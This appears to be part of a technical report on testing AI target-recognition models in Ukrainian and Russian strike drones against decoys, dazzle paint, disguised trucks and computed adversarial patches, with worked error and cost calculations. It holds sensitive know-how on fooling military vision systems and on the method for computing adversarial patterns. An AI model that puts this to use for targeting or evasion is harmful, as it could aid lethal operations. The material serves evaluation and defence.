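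Robust versions of conformal prediction can keep their guarantee under attacks or shifts, as *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025) notes. These guarantees generally cover changes up to a stated size, and an enemy may make larger ones.

### The cost of declining

A stricter threshold rejects more unfamiliar objects, including real targets whose appearance has changed. In this invented example, the altered military vehicles carry nets, cages or unusual loads, and the civilian vehicles belong to no class in the catalogue. The figures are the share of each group that the model reports as military.

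| Threshold | Unaltered military | Altered military | Unknown civilian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97% | 80% | 40% |
| 80% | 92% | 55% | 15% |
| 95% | 80% | 25% | 4% |

Raising the confidence threshold from 50% to 95% cuts false reports of unknown civilian vehicles to a tenth of their previous number. It also makes the model miss more than two-thirds of the altered military vehicles it would have reported at 50%. In a trial with only unaltered vehicles, the share reported would fall only from 97% to 80%.

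Better scores can reduce this trade-off but not eliminate it. *Known Meets Unknown* (2025) attributes part of the difficulty to unknown objects that resemble known classes so closely that the scores of the two overlap, however good the method is. For example, a civilian lorry with a canvas cover and an army lorry of the same make may differ only in their paint.

A model can abstain more often on vehicle types it knows when the images come from a new source. *An Open-Source Two-Stage Computer Vision Pipeline for Fine-Grained Vehicle Classification* (2026) tested a civilian classifier that abstains when its confidence is low. On images from a new source, it abstained on 25.0% of minivans, up from 2.4%, but on only 7.1% of passenger cars, up from 5.5%. The paper treats the increase as a sign that the mechanism works, because the classifier also recognised minivans less well in the new images.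 However, a user still gets no answer for a quarter of the minivans, and an average over all vehicles would hide this problem.

If the scores are calibrated, the user can derive a threshold from the costs of the two mistakes. Let F be the cost of attacking a wrong object and M the cost of letting a real target go. Attacking has the lower expected cost when (1 − p) × F < p × M, so the threshold is

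t = F / (F + M)

If a wrong attack is nine times as bad as a missed target, the threshold t is 90%. After a distribution shift, only 60% of the answers scored at 90% might be right, and the formula would permit attacks that the user meant to rule out. International humanitarian law also imposes duties in case of doubt, however the user weighs the two errors.

Published error rates often rest on a threshold that a weapon couldn't have used, because a weapon's threshold must be set before it is deployed. *Cross-Receiver Open-Set Radio Frequency Fingerprinting via Structure-First Adaptation* (2026), a paper on identifying radio transmitters, sets the threshold for its benchmark figure on the test data, so that exactly 90% of the known transmitters there pass. For deployment, it sets the threshold on older data and measures how many unknown transmitters that threshold accepts.

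*Circumventing Magnitude Collapse via Modular Two-Stage Open-Set Recognition* (2026) includes a measure for this case that fixes the threshold on validation data, then combines the share of known objects classified correctly with the share of unknown objects rejected. The measure weights these shares by the numbers of known and unknown objects in the test, which may differ greatly from the numbers on a real road. For a weapon, the evaluator should report the two shares separately and add a column for altered military vehicles.

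## Testing against decoys and disguised equipment

A net or cage fitted for some other reason can still change a truck enough for a model to miss it. An enemy who expects drones with recognition models can also disguise a truck so that the model misses it, or put out an imitation truck as a decoy, so that the model reports a catalogued class that isn't there and the drones attack the decoy.

Decoys and disguises need separate tests because decoys cause false alarms and disguises cause misses. Disguising a vehicle is also easier than making a convincing decoy. A decoy has to resemble one particular class closely enough to pass the confidence threshold from whatever angle the drone approaches, whereas a disguise only has to push a real vehicle's score below that threshold, which many different changes in appearance can do.

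News reports of "fooled drones" often leave out whether the deception worked on a pilot watching video, an air defence radar or a recognition model. Only the last case gives a buyer any evidence about the model.

### How an enemy infers the class list

The Hornet's class list is secret, but Russian troops can see what the drones hit and what they fly past, so they can decide what to imitate without taking a drone apart. Focus' *Манекени у спорядженні біля доріг*, a Ukrainian news report that draws on Militarnyi, describes an example from 2026. In April, drones of Ukraine's Azov corps attacked trucks and fuel tankers around occupied Donetsk. Russia strengthened the protection of its convoys, partly with mobile fire groups, small teams that shoot at drones. In May, Ukrainian military intelligence hit fire groups as well as trucks and tankers on the routes to Crimea. Dummy fire groups later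 appeared beside the roads.

Strikes are still an imperfect guide to what is in a drone's catalogue, because an operator may have chosen the targets. If a drone selected its own targets and attacked 80% of the trucks it passed, it would leave three in a row alone less than 1% of the time (0.2³ = 0.8%), so passing three vans without attacking would suggest that vans were not in its catalogue. If an operator chose the targets, he may have spared the same vans to save the drone for a fuel tanker.

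Manufacturers also reveal classes in their advertising. Grey Dynamics' *Cinder*, a profile of an American attack drone, reports Teledyne's claim that the recognition software it supplies for the drone can distinguish T-62, T-72, T-80 and T-90 tanks. Ukrainian firms encrypt their onboard software, which CSIS says makes captured drones hard to copy. Encryption protects the trained network, but the enemy can still see which targets were hit, such as fuel tankers. Evaluators should test the model on the assumption that the enemy will know its main classes within weeks of the first strikes.

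### The cues a decoy has to copy

An enemy who knows the class may still not know which features the model uses to recognize it. RFE/RL names dark green paint and the "Z" that Russia puts on its vehicles as obvious candidates. A model that relies on such cues might accept a crude copy that would not fool a soldier, or reject a good copy for a reason a soldier could not see.

In visible light, the cues include outline, proportions, colours and shadow. Russia has painted silhouettes of Tu-95 bombers on the tarmac at its Engels-2 air base and the outline of a submarine, with a fake sail (the tower on top of the hull), at a naval base, according to The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers*. A flat painting has the right outline only from nearly straight above. When a camera is pointed down at an angle θ below the horizontal, the painting's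 apparent length along the line of sight is sin θ of its true length, or 71% at 45 degrees and 24% at 14 degrees. The painting has no height and casts no shadow. It might pass for an aircraft in images from a satellite or a steeply diving missile, but it would look like a dark smear on the concrete in images from a drone approaching at low altitude.

A decoy needs different features to fool a thermal camera. A plain inflatable lacks the hot patches of a recently driven vehicle, and its fabric holds little heat, so it warms and cools faster than a steel hull. Radar is even harder to fool with cloth, because most of the signal passes through it. The decoy needs metal or a metallic coating, and to fool an imaging radar it must also produce bright spots in roughly the right places in the image.

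A lack of normal activity around a decoy can also expose it. General David Allvin, then chief of staff of the US Air Force, said in August 2024 that nobody could just put up an inflatable F-35 and expect it to pass for a real one. He asked how a decoy could mimic a "pattern of life", meaning the routine of fuel trucks, ground crews and departures around a real aircraft. Analysts and software that watch an airfield for weeks can look for this routine, but a strike drone that sees a vehicle for 20 seconds can't.

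### Inflatable and wooden vehicles

In November 2026 an investigation by The Telegraph found Chinese manufacturers offering inflatable fighter aircraft, armoured vehicles, artillery and missile launchers. El Español's *Cazas de combate y tanques hinchables "low cost"* (2026) reports that some of the aircraft cost a few hundred dollars. The manufacturers advertise certain models as imitating the heat and radio signatures of the originals, and they also advertise shelters that give off heat as if equipment were inside.

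These are advertising claims, and it is unclear how many such decoys Russia has bought. TechRadar's *From inflatable Chinese jets to fake F-16s* reports Russian imports from China worth at least $121.8 million under the relevant customs code, but that code also covers camping and sports goods. Russian media reported a firmer and much smaller figure, decoy purchases of almost $600,000 in 2021.

Ukraine builds decoys as well. The steel company Metinvest announced in August 2023 that it had delivered 250 replicas of guns and radars to the armed forces, according to Berliner Zeitung's *Russische Truppen sollen KI-Drohnen mit Puppen in Uniform täuschen*. Mykola Oleshchuk, then commander of Ukraine's air force, said in 2024 that Russian missiles had hit dummy Patriot air defence systems and dummy aircraft.

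If Oleshchuk was right, the decoys most likely deceived people, because officers normally choose the targets of long-range missiles beforehand from reconnaissance pictures, and the missile flies to the marked place. The Telegraph's investigation also concerns human intelligence work. Its experts describe decoys that made Ukraine take time to check each target and use precision weapons on false ones. None of this shows how often an onboard model would mistake an inflatable tank for a real one.

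### Drones that look larger on radar

In this war, decoys have worked most clearly against radar. Since 2024 Russia has mixed unarmed Gerbera and Parodiya drones, made of foam and wood, into its attacks with armed Shaheds. Both decoys carry a Luneburg lens, a ball of layered material that focuses an incoming radar wave onto a reflector on its far side. The reflector sends the wave back towards the radar, so a small foam drone returns an echo close to that of a Shahed. *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* (Maurin, 2026) gives the decoys' cost as less than $10,000 each and cites media reports that they made up half of some swarms.

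A Western surface-to-air interceptor costs from several hundred thousand to several million dollars. A $500,000 interceptor costs at least 50 times as much as the decoy. Ukraine has partly avoided this imbalance by building cheap interceptors such as the Sting, which costs $2,500, less than the decoy it may be chasing.

The lens spoofs an air defence radar and so misleads the crew who decide whether to fire. It does not affect a model that works from camera images, but the case is still relevant to such models because it shows what happens when a system depends on one cue that an enemy can copy cheaply.

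Édouard Maurin, who served in a Ukrainian command post near Pokrovsk and now runs a company that makes decoys, argues that armies should try to deceive automated classifiers as well as commanders. His only first-hand example is a fake radio call that drew two Russian soldiers out of a bunker. He calls the effect on classifiers "my proposal, not an observed result". He expects a false signature to work best when first used, before developers have confirmed examples of it to train on.

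### The mannequins of November 2026

On 8 November 2026 the Ukrainian Telegram channel Exilenova+ published a video of dummy firing positions beside roads in occupied Ukraine. Photographs show pickup trucks carrying mannequins in uniforms and helmets next to mock machine guns. UNN's *Russians have begun placing soldier mannequins in the temporarily occupied territories* links the decoys to Ukraine's attacks on the R-280 highway to Crimea and to the Hornet-2, a drone that Russian bloggers say finds targets by itself.

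The mannequins were meant to fool Ukrainian drones, as the headline of Miller (2026) says: *Russia ‘uses dummy soldiers’ to fool Ukrainian drones*. The summary attached to the page wrongly says that "Russian AI systems" could mistake a mannequin for a soldier. The mannequins stand on territory that Russia holds, where the drones that attack soldiers are Ukrainian, and UNN, Focus and Berliner Zeitung all agree on this.

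Militarnyi's analysts said the mannequins were probably meant to fool a recognition model, but nobody on the Russian side has confirmed this. Russia was using mannequins before such models were common. UNIAN's *Росіяни розставляють на передовій манекени-приманки для fpv-дронів* describes uniformed dummies that Russian troops lined up in a wood in 2024, most likely to lure the human pilots of first-person-view drones. Keir Giles of Chatham House, a London research institute, pointed out that soldiers often play dead under a drone and that dummies could make a pilot doubt what he was seeing. A row of dummy fire groups might also persuade an operator to take another route, even if no recognition model classified them as people.

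UNN says there is no reliable data on whether the mannequins work. Nobody has yet shown that they deceived a pilot or a model.

### Tyres on aircraft

Satellite images from August 2023 show a Tu-95 at Engels-2 with car tyres spread over its wings and fuselage. Tu-160 bombers and Su-34 jets soon had them too. Some observers thought the tyres were improvised armour against drones. The War Zone argued that they were a disguise against missiles that compare the view from an infrared camera with stored images of the target. By then, Ukraine had received Storm Shadow missiles, which use such a camera, and reportedly had an adapted Neptune missile with one.

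In September 2024 Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, cited tyres on aircraft wings as a "classic unclassified example" during a discussion of AI at CSIS. She said the tyres make it difficult for many computer vision models to recognise a plane from above.

The War Zone took this as confirmation of its theory. Moore's rank makes the comment worth taking seriously, but in the quoted remarks she describes what happens to models in general. She doesn't name a weapon, give an error rate or explain how she knows what Russia intended. An image-matching missile also works differently from a classifier trained on thousands of pictures, so a result for one would not carry over to the other. The tyres probably do deceive some recognition models, but it is unknown whether they have ever saved a bomber.

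Moore argued that if an army needs six months to label new pictures and retrain its model to recognise aircraft with tyres on their wings, the enemy can put something else on the wings the next day. She wanted soldiers to be able to label what they see and start the retraining themselves.

### Striped trucks

Russian Ural and KAMAZ trucks with bold white patterns over their dark paint began appearing in photographs in late May 2026. Newdick (2026), in *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones*, distinguishes zebra-like stripes from a swirling, leaf-like design. Both patterns cover most of the truck, including the wheels. The British navy painted ships in a similar way in the First World War to make it hard for submarine crews to judge their course and speed by eye.

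Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, told RFE/RL that the paint pushes the trucks "out of distribution", so they no longer look like the classifier's training images. Geert De Cubber, an autonomous systems specialist at Belgium's military academy, agreed that patterns missing from the training data would affect a detector's performance.

This explains why a model might fail, but a model can still give the right class a high score when an image is unlike its training data. The stripes don't change the truck's outline or the position of its cab and load bed. A model that has learned those features may still classify it as a truck, while one that depends on plain green surfaces may not. Nobody outside the developer's team knows which kind the Hornet carries.

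The paint's effect also depends on the stage of the attack. Newdick suggests that it is meant to work during the search, when software has to pick out the truck from everything else on the road. Once the drone has locked on, strong black-and-white contrast may help the tracker. Because people notice the stripes at once, the paint helps the Russians only where software does the searching, or where one operator watches several drones and looks mainly at the boxes the software draws.

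Branka Marijan, a researcher at the Canadian peace institute Project Ploughshares, says in Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* that the paint would offer very little protection against a drone that relies mainly on heat. This is broadly right, though the stripes can show up faintly in a thermal image on a sunny day because white paint absorbs less sunlight than dark paint. The standard Hornet carries daylight cameras, so the stripes are more likely to fool it than a thermal drone.

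### No measured effect

No public report on the stripes contains a trial or a count of strikes. *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026), from Humphreys' own group at the UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory, states that such patterns can confuse optical systems, but it repeats his explanation and adds no experiment. One of the Russian bloggers who published the pictures gave his opinion that the paint was unlikely to affect modern algorithms. The Ukrainian drone commander Mykola Kolesnyk was also giving an opinion when he promised to hit "zebras, ostriches, rhinos" alike, as quoted on 3 June in UNITED24 Media's *Russia’s “Zebra” Vehicles Are Still Easy Prey for Ukrainian Drones, Commander Says*.

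A video of a burning striped truck would not settle the matter either, because it shows that drones can hit such trucks and not how often they do. For that, an analyst needs the share of striped trucks in the traffic as well as among the trucks hit. If 10% of trucks had stripes but only 5% of those hit did, a striped truck would run about half the risk of a plain one:

(0.05 / 0.10) / (0.95 / 0.90) = 0.47

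Even that could mislead, because drivers on the most dangerous roads have the most reason to paint their trucks, which would make the paint look less effective than it is.

An army can measure the effect of painted stripes on its own model with one truck and some paint. A drone flies 20 pairs of passes at the same range and angle, with the truck plain in one pass of each pair and striped in the other. Suppose the model detects only the plain truck in nine pairs, only the striped truck in one, and gives the same result for both in the remaining ten. If the stripes made no difference, a split at least this uneven, in either direction, would occur about 2% of the time. Repeating the test with the truck painted all white would help show whether the stripes themselves matter. If the model misses the white truck just as often, any unfamiliar colour will fool the model, and training it on striped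 trucks will not solve the problem.

### How long a pattern lasts

Humphreys expects any one paint scheme to work only briefly. Developers would retrain the classifier on thousands of images of striped trucks, the Russians would change the pattern, and the developers would have to retrain it again. The swirling design may already have been such a change. Brave1's spokesman told RFE/RL that the Russians keep testing new camouflage and that Ukraine keeps adapting too, but declined to give specifics. In an Economist article that Infobae published in Spanish, Brave1 claimed that Ukraine was adapting faster, but it gave no figures and had an interest in making that claim.

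The pattern may even become a liability. Newdick points out that a developer could train drones to search for the stripes, since nothing else on the battlefield looks like them and any match could be presumed hostile. Marijan warns against training the model too aggressively on the pattern, because it might flag a logo on a civilian van or something printed on a building. A test of the retrained model should therefore include striped objects that are not trucks, such as road barriers, awnings and advertising.

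The Economist article also mentions Russian drones with dazzle paint of their own, presumably to confuse Ukraine's interceptor drones.

### Military trucks that look civilian

Russian supply trucks have also begun to pass as civilian ones. The monitoring project Krymskyi Veter, cited by UNITED24 Media, links the growing use of civilian-looking vehicles to restrictions on Russian freight traffic through occupied Kherson region, which followed repeated drone attacks.

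Unlike a striped truck, which looks like nothing in the catalogue, a military truck in a haulier's colours looks like a class that the catalogue may well contain and that the weapon is supposed to leave alone. The model can label it "civilian truck" with high confidence, and no test for unfamiliar objects will flag it.

Retraining is also a poor remedy. If developers teach the model to report disguised trucks as military, it will report civilian trucks too, because the pictures barely differ. De Cubber gives the example that nobody would want a model trained on military buses to detect school buses too. Telling disguised trucks from civilian ones requires information from outside the image, such as earlier reconnaissance drone footage of the truck leaving a depot. An evaluator can still measure these errors by counting how many disguised trucks the model misses and, after any retraining,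 how many civilian trucks it reports as military.

### Do models see through decoys better than people do?

CSIS contradicts most of the reports on camouflage. One key finding of its March 2025 study of Ukrainian systems is that AI-powered software "counters decoys and camouflage, which can deceive the human eye". CSIS explains that software doesn't tire and picks up small differences that people miss. But in the same study, it lists decoys and camouflage among the most pressing challenges for automatic target recognition and says they confound both algorithms and operators. It gives no test figures for either statement.

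Both statements can be true, but of different decoys. If a developer has hundreds of pictures of one type of inflatable tank, the network can learn its seams, its sagging gun barrel or the odd shine of its fabric, and may spot that type faster than a tired soldier. A model trained without such pictures has not been trained to tell the inflatable from a real tank. CSIS reports that Ukrainian engineers keep retraining their models on new operational data because of decoys and camouflage, which suggests that any advantage over people depends on continued retraining.

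People have knowledge that a recognition model lacks. A soldier who has never seen a zebra-striped truck would still recognize one as a truck, and a soldier who sees a tank in fresh mud with no track marks may suspect a decoy. Maven also had trouble telling intact tanks from tanks without turrets, a difference that is obvious to a person with a clear picture.

To compare a model fairly with drone operators, an evaluator would show both the same clips, with the same time limit, and record what share of the real vehicles and what share of the decoys each would attack. Suppose operators attack 90% of the real vehicles and 50% of the decoys, and the model attacks 80% and 40%. The model's lower decoy figure may only mean that it reports fewer targets of any kind. The evaluator should lower the model's detection threshold until it also attacks 90% of the real vehicles, and then compare the decoy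 figures. The decoys should include types that neither the model's developer nor the operators have seen before.

### Counting wasted strikes

The share of strikes that a force wastes on decoys depends on the number of decoys as well as on the model. For N_r real vehicles, of which the model engages a share r, and N_d decoys, of which it engages a share d, the wasted share is

W = N_d × d / (N_r × r + N_d × d)

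In a hypothetical case, a model encounters 10 real vehicles and 20 decoys. It engages 80% of the real vehicles and 40% of the decoys, using one drone each time and always hitting. It hits eight of each, so half of its strikes are wasted even though it is twice as likely to attack a real vehicle as a decoy.

The developer then retrains the model on pictures of the decoys, after which the model engages only 10% of them. Retraining may leave its recognition of real vehicles unchanged, or it may make the model less likely to engage those too. The table shows both outcomes, with the second at 60%.

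| Model | Real vehicles hit | Decoys hit | Strikes wasted | Drones per real vehicle hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8 | 8 | 50% | 2.0 |
| Retrained, real vehicles at 80% | 8 | 2 | 20% | 1.25 |
| Retrained, real vehicles at 60% | 6 | 2 | 25% | 1.33 |

The 60% model lets four of the ten real vehicles go, compared with two for the original 80% model. It would look nearly as good as the original if they were compared only on the wasted share.

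Whether that trade-off is acceptable depends on whether the force is short of drones or time. RFE/RL gives the reported price of a Hornet as $6,000, so each real vehicle hit costs $12,000 in drones with the original model and $8,000 with the 60% model. A unit with only eight drones will, on average, hit four real vehicles and four decoys with the original model, and six real vehicles with the 60% model. If drones are plentiful but the convoy will be gone in an hour, the original model hits eight real vehicles and the 60% model still hits six.

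The enemy can increase the waste without altering the model, either by adding decoys or by disguising real vehicles. Doubling the decoys to 40 raises the original model's waste from 50% to 67%. Painting the real vehicles so that the model engages only 40% of them also raises it from 50% to 67%, without any added decoys, and halves the number of real vehicles hit. A trial that tests decoys beside undisguised vehicles will therefore underestimate the waste if the enemy uses both methods.

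These percentages look more exact than a trial could make them. If the 40% came from only 20 passes over decoys, the wasted share could plausibly be anywhere from about 32% to 62%, even if the 80% for real vehicles were exactly right. The evaluator should also report the two engagement rates as well as the wasted share, because the wasted share depends on the number of decoys, which is unknown for the next battle.

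### What a second sensor adds

A cheap inflatable decoy has no engine, so a thermal camera is an obvious way to identify it. According to Grey Dynamics, the Cinder drone's onboard software uses the thermal imager to determine whether a vehicle's engine is running, which is supposed to separate live targets from burned-out vehicles and inflatable decoys. This is the manufacturer's description, without test results, and the drone was not in operational use when Grey Dynamics published its profile.

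The check treats having a warm engine as the same thing as being a real vehicle. It rejects a real rocket launcher that has gone cold after standing under trees since the previous evening, and it accepts a decoy with a heater. The Chinese manufacturers advertise decoys that imitate heat. A wreck that burned an hour earlier may also be warm, though a good thermal model could detect that the heat is in the wrong places. Fog and the daily moments of thermal crossover remove the thermal information altogether.

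The benefit of the second sensor also depends on the rule for combining it with the first. In the following invented example, the camera accepts objects at the rates from the wasted-strike case, and striped trucks at 40%. The thermal check accepts 70% of real trucks, because the others are parked and cold, along with 10% of unheated decoys and 70% of heated ones. The calculation assumes the two sensors err independently.

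| Object | Camera alone | Both must accept | Either is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain truck | 80% | 56% | 94% |
| Striped truck | 40% | 28% | 82% |
| Unheated decoy | 40% | 4% | 46% |
| Heated decoy | 40% | 28% | 82% |

Requiring both sensors to accept a target works very well against unheated decoys. With 10 plain trucks and 20 unheated decoys, the drones hit 5.6 trucks and 0.8 decoys on average, and the share of hits wasted on decoys falls from 50% to about 13%. With 20 heated decoys instead, they hit 5.6 trucks and 5.6 decoys, which brings the wasted share back to 50%, and they hit fewer trucks than with the camera alone.

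The same rule makes stripes more effective, because a truck that fools either sensor escapes. Accepting a target when either sensor does recovers most of the striped trucks but also accepts most of the heated decoys. The striped truck and the heated decoy have identical rows in the table, so no rule based only on these yes-or-no answers could separate them. A designer could do somewhat better by combining the sensors' scores, or by comparing the location of the heat with the location of the engine in the camera image. Nick Reynolds, a land warfare researcher at the Royal United Services Institute in London, told the reporters that much depends on how a drone combines its optical and thermal cameras, and on whether the paint also reduces the truck's heat signature.

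Real sensors also fail together more often than the table assumes. A net can hide both a truck's outline and its engine, and rain blurs one image while cooling the surfaces shown in the other. The trial should record both sensors on the same passes and count how often they are wrong together, instead of multiplying their separate error rates. It needs both warm trucks and trucks that have stood overnight, and both heated and unheated decoys.

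A second sensor can be worth having even if the enemy eventually learns to fool it. Robert Tollast, also of the Royal United Services Institute, notes that decoys are far simpler to make than the equipment they copy, so an army can produce them in quantity. A decoy that must also be warm and reflect radar in the right places is more expensive and takes longer to set up. An evaluator can measure the expense by giving a separate team a budget and a week to build decoys, then recording the price of the cheapest one that the model engages as often as a real vehicle.

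## Testing against patterns computed to fool the model

As far as anyone knows, people chose the stripes on Russian trucks and the tyres on Russian bombers by guessing what would confuse software. An attacker who has a copy of a recognition model, or of a similar one, can instead use an optimisation program to search for the most damaging pattern. Researchers call an input altered in this way an adversarial example. The method works extremely well on stored images but much less predictably on real vehicles, so an evaluator needs to know which of the two a published success rate describes.

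### How small changes add up

Training adjusts a network's weights to lower its penalty on each image. An attack leaves the weights alone and adjusts the image to raise the penalty. For an image x with correct class y, the attacker looks for the change δ that solves

maximise J(x + δ, y), with |δ_i| ≤ ε for every pixel i

where J is the penalty and ε is the largest change the attacker allows in any pixel. Szegedy and colleagues discovered the effect in 2013, using a slow search and changes too small for people to notice.

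Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced the search with a single step. The software that trains a network can also compute how fast the penalty rises as each pixel gets brighter. This list of rates is the gradient, written ∇ₓJ. The attack brightens a pixel by ε where its rate is positive and darkens it by ε where its rate is negative:

δ = ε × sign(∇ₓJ)

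A linear model shows why this does so much damage. Suppose the model multiplies the brightness of each of 10,000 pixels by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a confidence score for "tank". Brightness runs from 0 to 1, and the weights have an average size of 0.01. Before the attack the total is 1.5, which gives a confidence of 82%. The attacker then changes every pixel by 0.02, always in the direction that lowers the total. This lowers the total by 0.02 × 0.01 × 10,000 = 2.0, to −0.5, and the confidence falls to 38%.

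A person would hardly notice a 2% change in brightness. Random noise of the same strength would hardly affect the model either, because its effects on the total mostly cancel out. If all the weights were the same size, the noise would typically move the total by only 0.02, and the confidence would stay at about 82%.

Goodfellow and colleagues tested the step on a network that reads handwritten digits. The network misclassified 89.4% of the attacked images with an average confidence of 97.6%, so a confidence threshold would have stopped few of the errors. The changes were large, up to a quarter of the brightness range, although people can still read such digits.

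They argued that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like the linear model above. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found evidence against this. The argument assumes that a network's output follows a straight line along the attack direction, but the paper found that it bends more in that direction than in random ones. The step works in practice whether or not their explanation is right.

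### From pixels to paint

An enemy on the ground can change only the object, so the printer, light, distance and angle all alter the pattern before it reaches the model. *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2021) reviews earlier work on this problem. Kurakin and colleagues printed attacked images and photographed them with a phone, which weakened the attack. In 2017 Lu and colleagues confirmed that attacks also weaken when the images are viewed from other angles and distances. Their paper's title included the phrase "no need to worry", in reference to self-driving cars. Later that year, three of them published another paper, *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*.

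Athalye and colleagues had meanwhile proposed building the disturbances into the search. The software pastes the pattern p into many pictures, each time with a random transformation t that turns, shrinks or brightens it. It then looks for the pattern with the lowest average score s for the object:

minimise over p the average of s(x with t(p) pasted in)

Suppose one pattern lowers the score to 10% from one angle but leaves it at 85% from two others, while a second pattern lowers it to 40% from all three. The average scores are 60% and 40%, so the search selects the second pattern, even though the first lowers the score further from one angle.

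In 2017 Brown and colleagues introduced the adversarial patch, a printed square that works in any scene and can make a classifier return whichever class the attacker chooses. In 2019 Thys and colleagues hid people from a YOLOv2 detector with a piece of printed cardboard. When computing the printed pattern, they also penalised colours that a printer can't reproduce and patterns that look like fine noise.

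A pattern that covers a whole vehicle is harder to make than one printed on a flat square, because the camera may approach from any side. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) notes that different viewing angles can require conflicting changes to the same area of paint. The camera's distance also affects how much of the pattern each training image helps to improve.

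### Printed patterns on aircraft and cars

TNO and the Dutch defence ministry tested adversarial patches on aircraft in satellite and aerial images. *Adversarial Patch Camouflage against Aerial Detection* (Adhikari, den Hollander and colleagues, 2020) describes a workflow in which software screens drone footage and an analyst looks only at what it reports. The analyst would easily notice a bright patch on a jet, but would never see the image if the software missed the jet.

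The team computed its patches with full access to a YOLOv2 detector and pasted them into about 850 test images. It also pasted in random-noise patches of the same size, to separate the effect of the pattern from the effect of covering part of the aircraft. It then measured the detector's average precision.

| Patch | Random noise | Computed pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Large, on the aircraft | 52.3% | 5.6% |
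| Small, on the aircraft | 94.0% | 37.8% |
| Large, beside the aircraft | 99.0% | 83.3% |

The large patch was a fifth of the width and height of the aircraft's bounding box, and the small one was a tenth, so the small patch covered 1% of the box. On a bomber 50 metres across, it would still be a sheet about 5 metres wide. Adhikari and colleagues counted the detector's own answers on unaltered images as correct, so the score without a patch is 100% by definition and the table does not measure the detector's accuracy. They did not print the patches but expected printed versions to have a similar effect, which later results only partly support.

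Du and colleagues at the University of Adelaide trained a YOLOv3 detector to find cars from above, then used full access to the detector to compute patterns to fool it, which they printed. One pattern was a sheet for the roof, about 1.2 by 0.8 metres, and the other was a set of strips laid on the ground around the car. They filmed a street from a tenth floor, 40 metres up, and a car park from a drone at 60 metres. The table gives the detector's average score for each car with the pattern, as a share of its score for the same car without the pattern, so lower figures mean a stronger attack.

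| Place and pattern | Grey car | White car | Blue car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Street, roof, parked in sun | 25% | 29% | – |
| Street, roof, parked in shade | 26% | 20% | – |
| Street, roof, moving | 34% | 29% | – |
| Street, strips, parked in sun | 43% | 75% | – |
| Car park, roof, parked in sun | 51% | 75% | – |
| Car park, roof, parked in shade | – | – | 21% |

The team claims reductions of 25% to 85%, although the largest in these results is 80%. An object can also still be detected after its score is reduced. If the white car in the car park scored 90% without the patch, it would average 67% with it, and a weapon with a threshold of 50% would still report it in most frames. The strips worked better than the roof patch when the team pasted both into stored images, but worse once printed.

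The conditions favoured the attacker, because the team had the whole model and computed each pattern from pictures of the street or car park where it would be used. The printed tests also lacked a random pattern for comparison. In the stored car-park images, a random roof pattern lowered the scores by 51% on average, which was more than the computed pattern achieved on two of the three real cars there, the grey and white ones. So it isn't clear how much of the effect in the car park came from the computation and how much from having a large coloured sheet on the roof.

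In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) repeated the stored-image part of this work and also measured detection. Mean average precision fell from 56.2% without a patch to 20.0% with a random roof patch and 6.0% with a computed one, so the random patch alone accounts for 36 of the 50 points lost. The physical results in their paper are figures Du and colleagues had already published, so they don't count as a second outdoor test.

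Woo and Lee's results also depend on the metric. Roof patches trained with artificial rain, fog and snow lowered the detector's scores by 54%, compared with 73% for patches trained without these effects, so they conclude that weather training doesn't help the attacker. But the weather-trained patches lowered average precision further, to 4.1%. A buyer who wants to know whether the detector still finds the car therefore has reason to conclude that weather training does help the attacker.

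### Patterns that also work in thermal images

Ordinary ink, like paint, mostly disappears in a thermal image. In *CDUPatch*, Long, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tried to fool recognition models in both daylight and thermal images with one printed board. The team, mainly from the Chinese Academy of Military Science, made use of colours warming up differently in sunlight. They photographed printed colours with both kinds of camera, trained a small network to predict how each colour would look in thermal images, and then computed a single pattern for both kinds of image.

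The success rate is the share of detected vehicles that the detector no longer finds, at a threshold of 50%. When the attacker had full access to the model, the success rate on stored drone images was 70.4% against YOLOv3, 66.7% against YOLOv5, 57.5% against YOLOv8 and 63.2% against Faster R-CNN, an older detector of a different design. Random patches had success rates of 2% to 11%. In a test on the team's own images, the success rate against thermal detection by YOLOv5 was 73.8% with the step that predicts heat and 20.7% without it. As with heated decoys, a second sensor gives rather little protection against an attacker who has planned for it.

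The result also depends on the threshold. Against YOLOv5 on the same images, the attack succeeded 64.0% of the time at a threshold of 30% and 75.6% at 70%. A reconnaissance drone whose operator checks many low-scoring detections is therefore a little harder to fool than a weapon that acts only on high scores.

Long and colleagues also used commercial drones to film a car with a 1.2-metre board on its roof. They report that the board worked from about 10 to 100 metres away, but they don't say how many passes they flew or in what share of frames the detector missed the car. They also say it stopped working beyond an angle of 50 to 60 degrees, which they describe once as the car's heading and once as the angle between board and camera. If it is the angle between board and camera, the board wouldn't work against a drone approaching low, because a camera pointed 14 degrees below horizontal views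 a flat roof from 76 degrees off the perpendicular. The heat pattern also depends on sunshine and should fade after dark.

*MEC-Patch* (2026) relies on materials instead of colours, choosing metals, plastics and coatings from a library according to how strongly each emits infrared radiation. The most impressive thermal result is the 92.59% success rate that *Thermal Topology Collapse* (2026) reports for cold patches in physical tests against pedestrian detectors. A warm person against a cooler street is a much simpler target than a truck with a hot engine and sun-warmed panels.

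### Patterns for a whole vehicle

A patch on a truck's roof does nothing against a camera that films the truck's side. Several recent studies therefore compute a pattern for the entire surface by rendering a three-dimensional model of the vehicle from many positions. *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception* (2026) describes a test on a full-size Audi. The team filmed the car in its normal paint, in a pattern from earlier research and in a new pattern, then ran detection models meant for self-driving cars on the footage. The team had computed the new pattern without using the inner workings of those models. Comparing three finishes on one car is a sound design, but the cameras were at the height of other road users, so the test did not cover views from the air.

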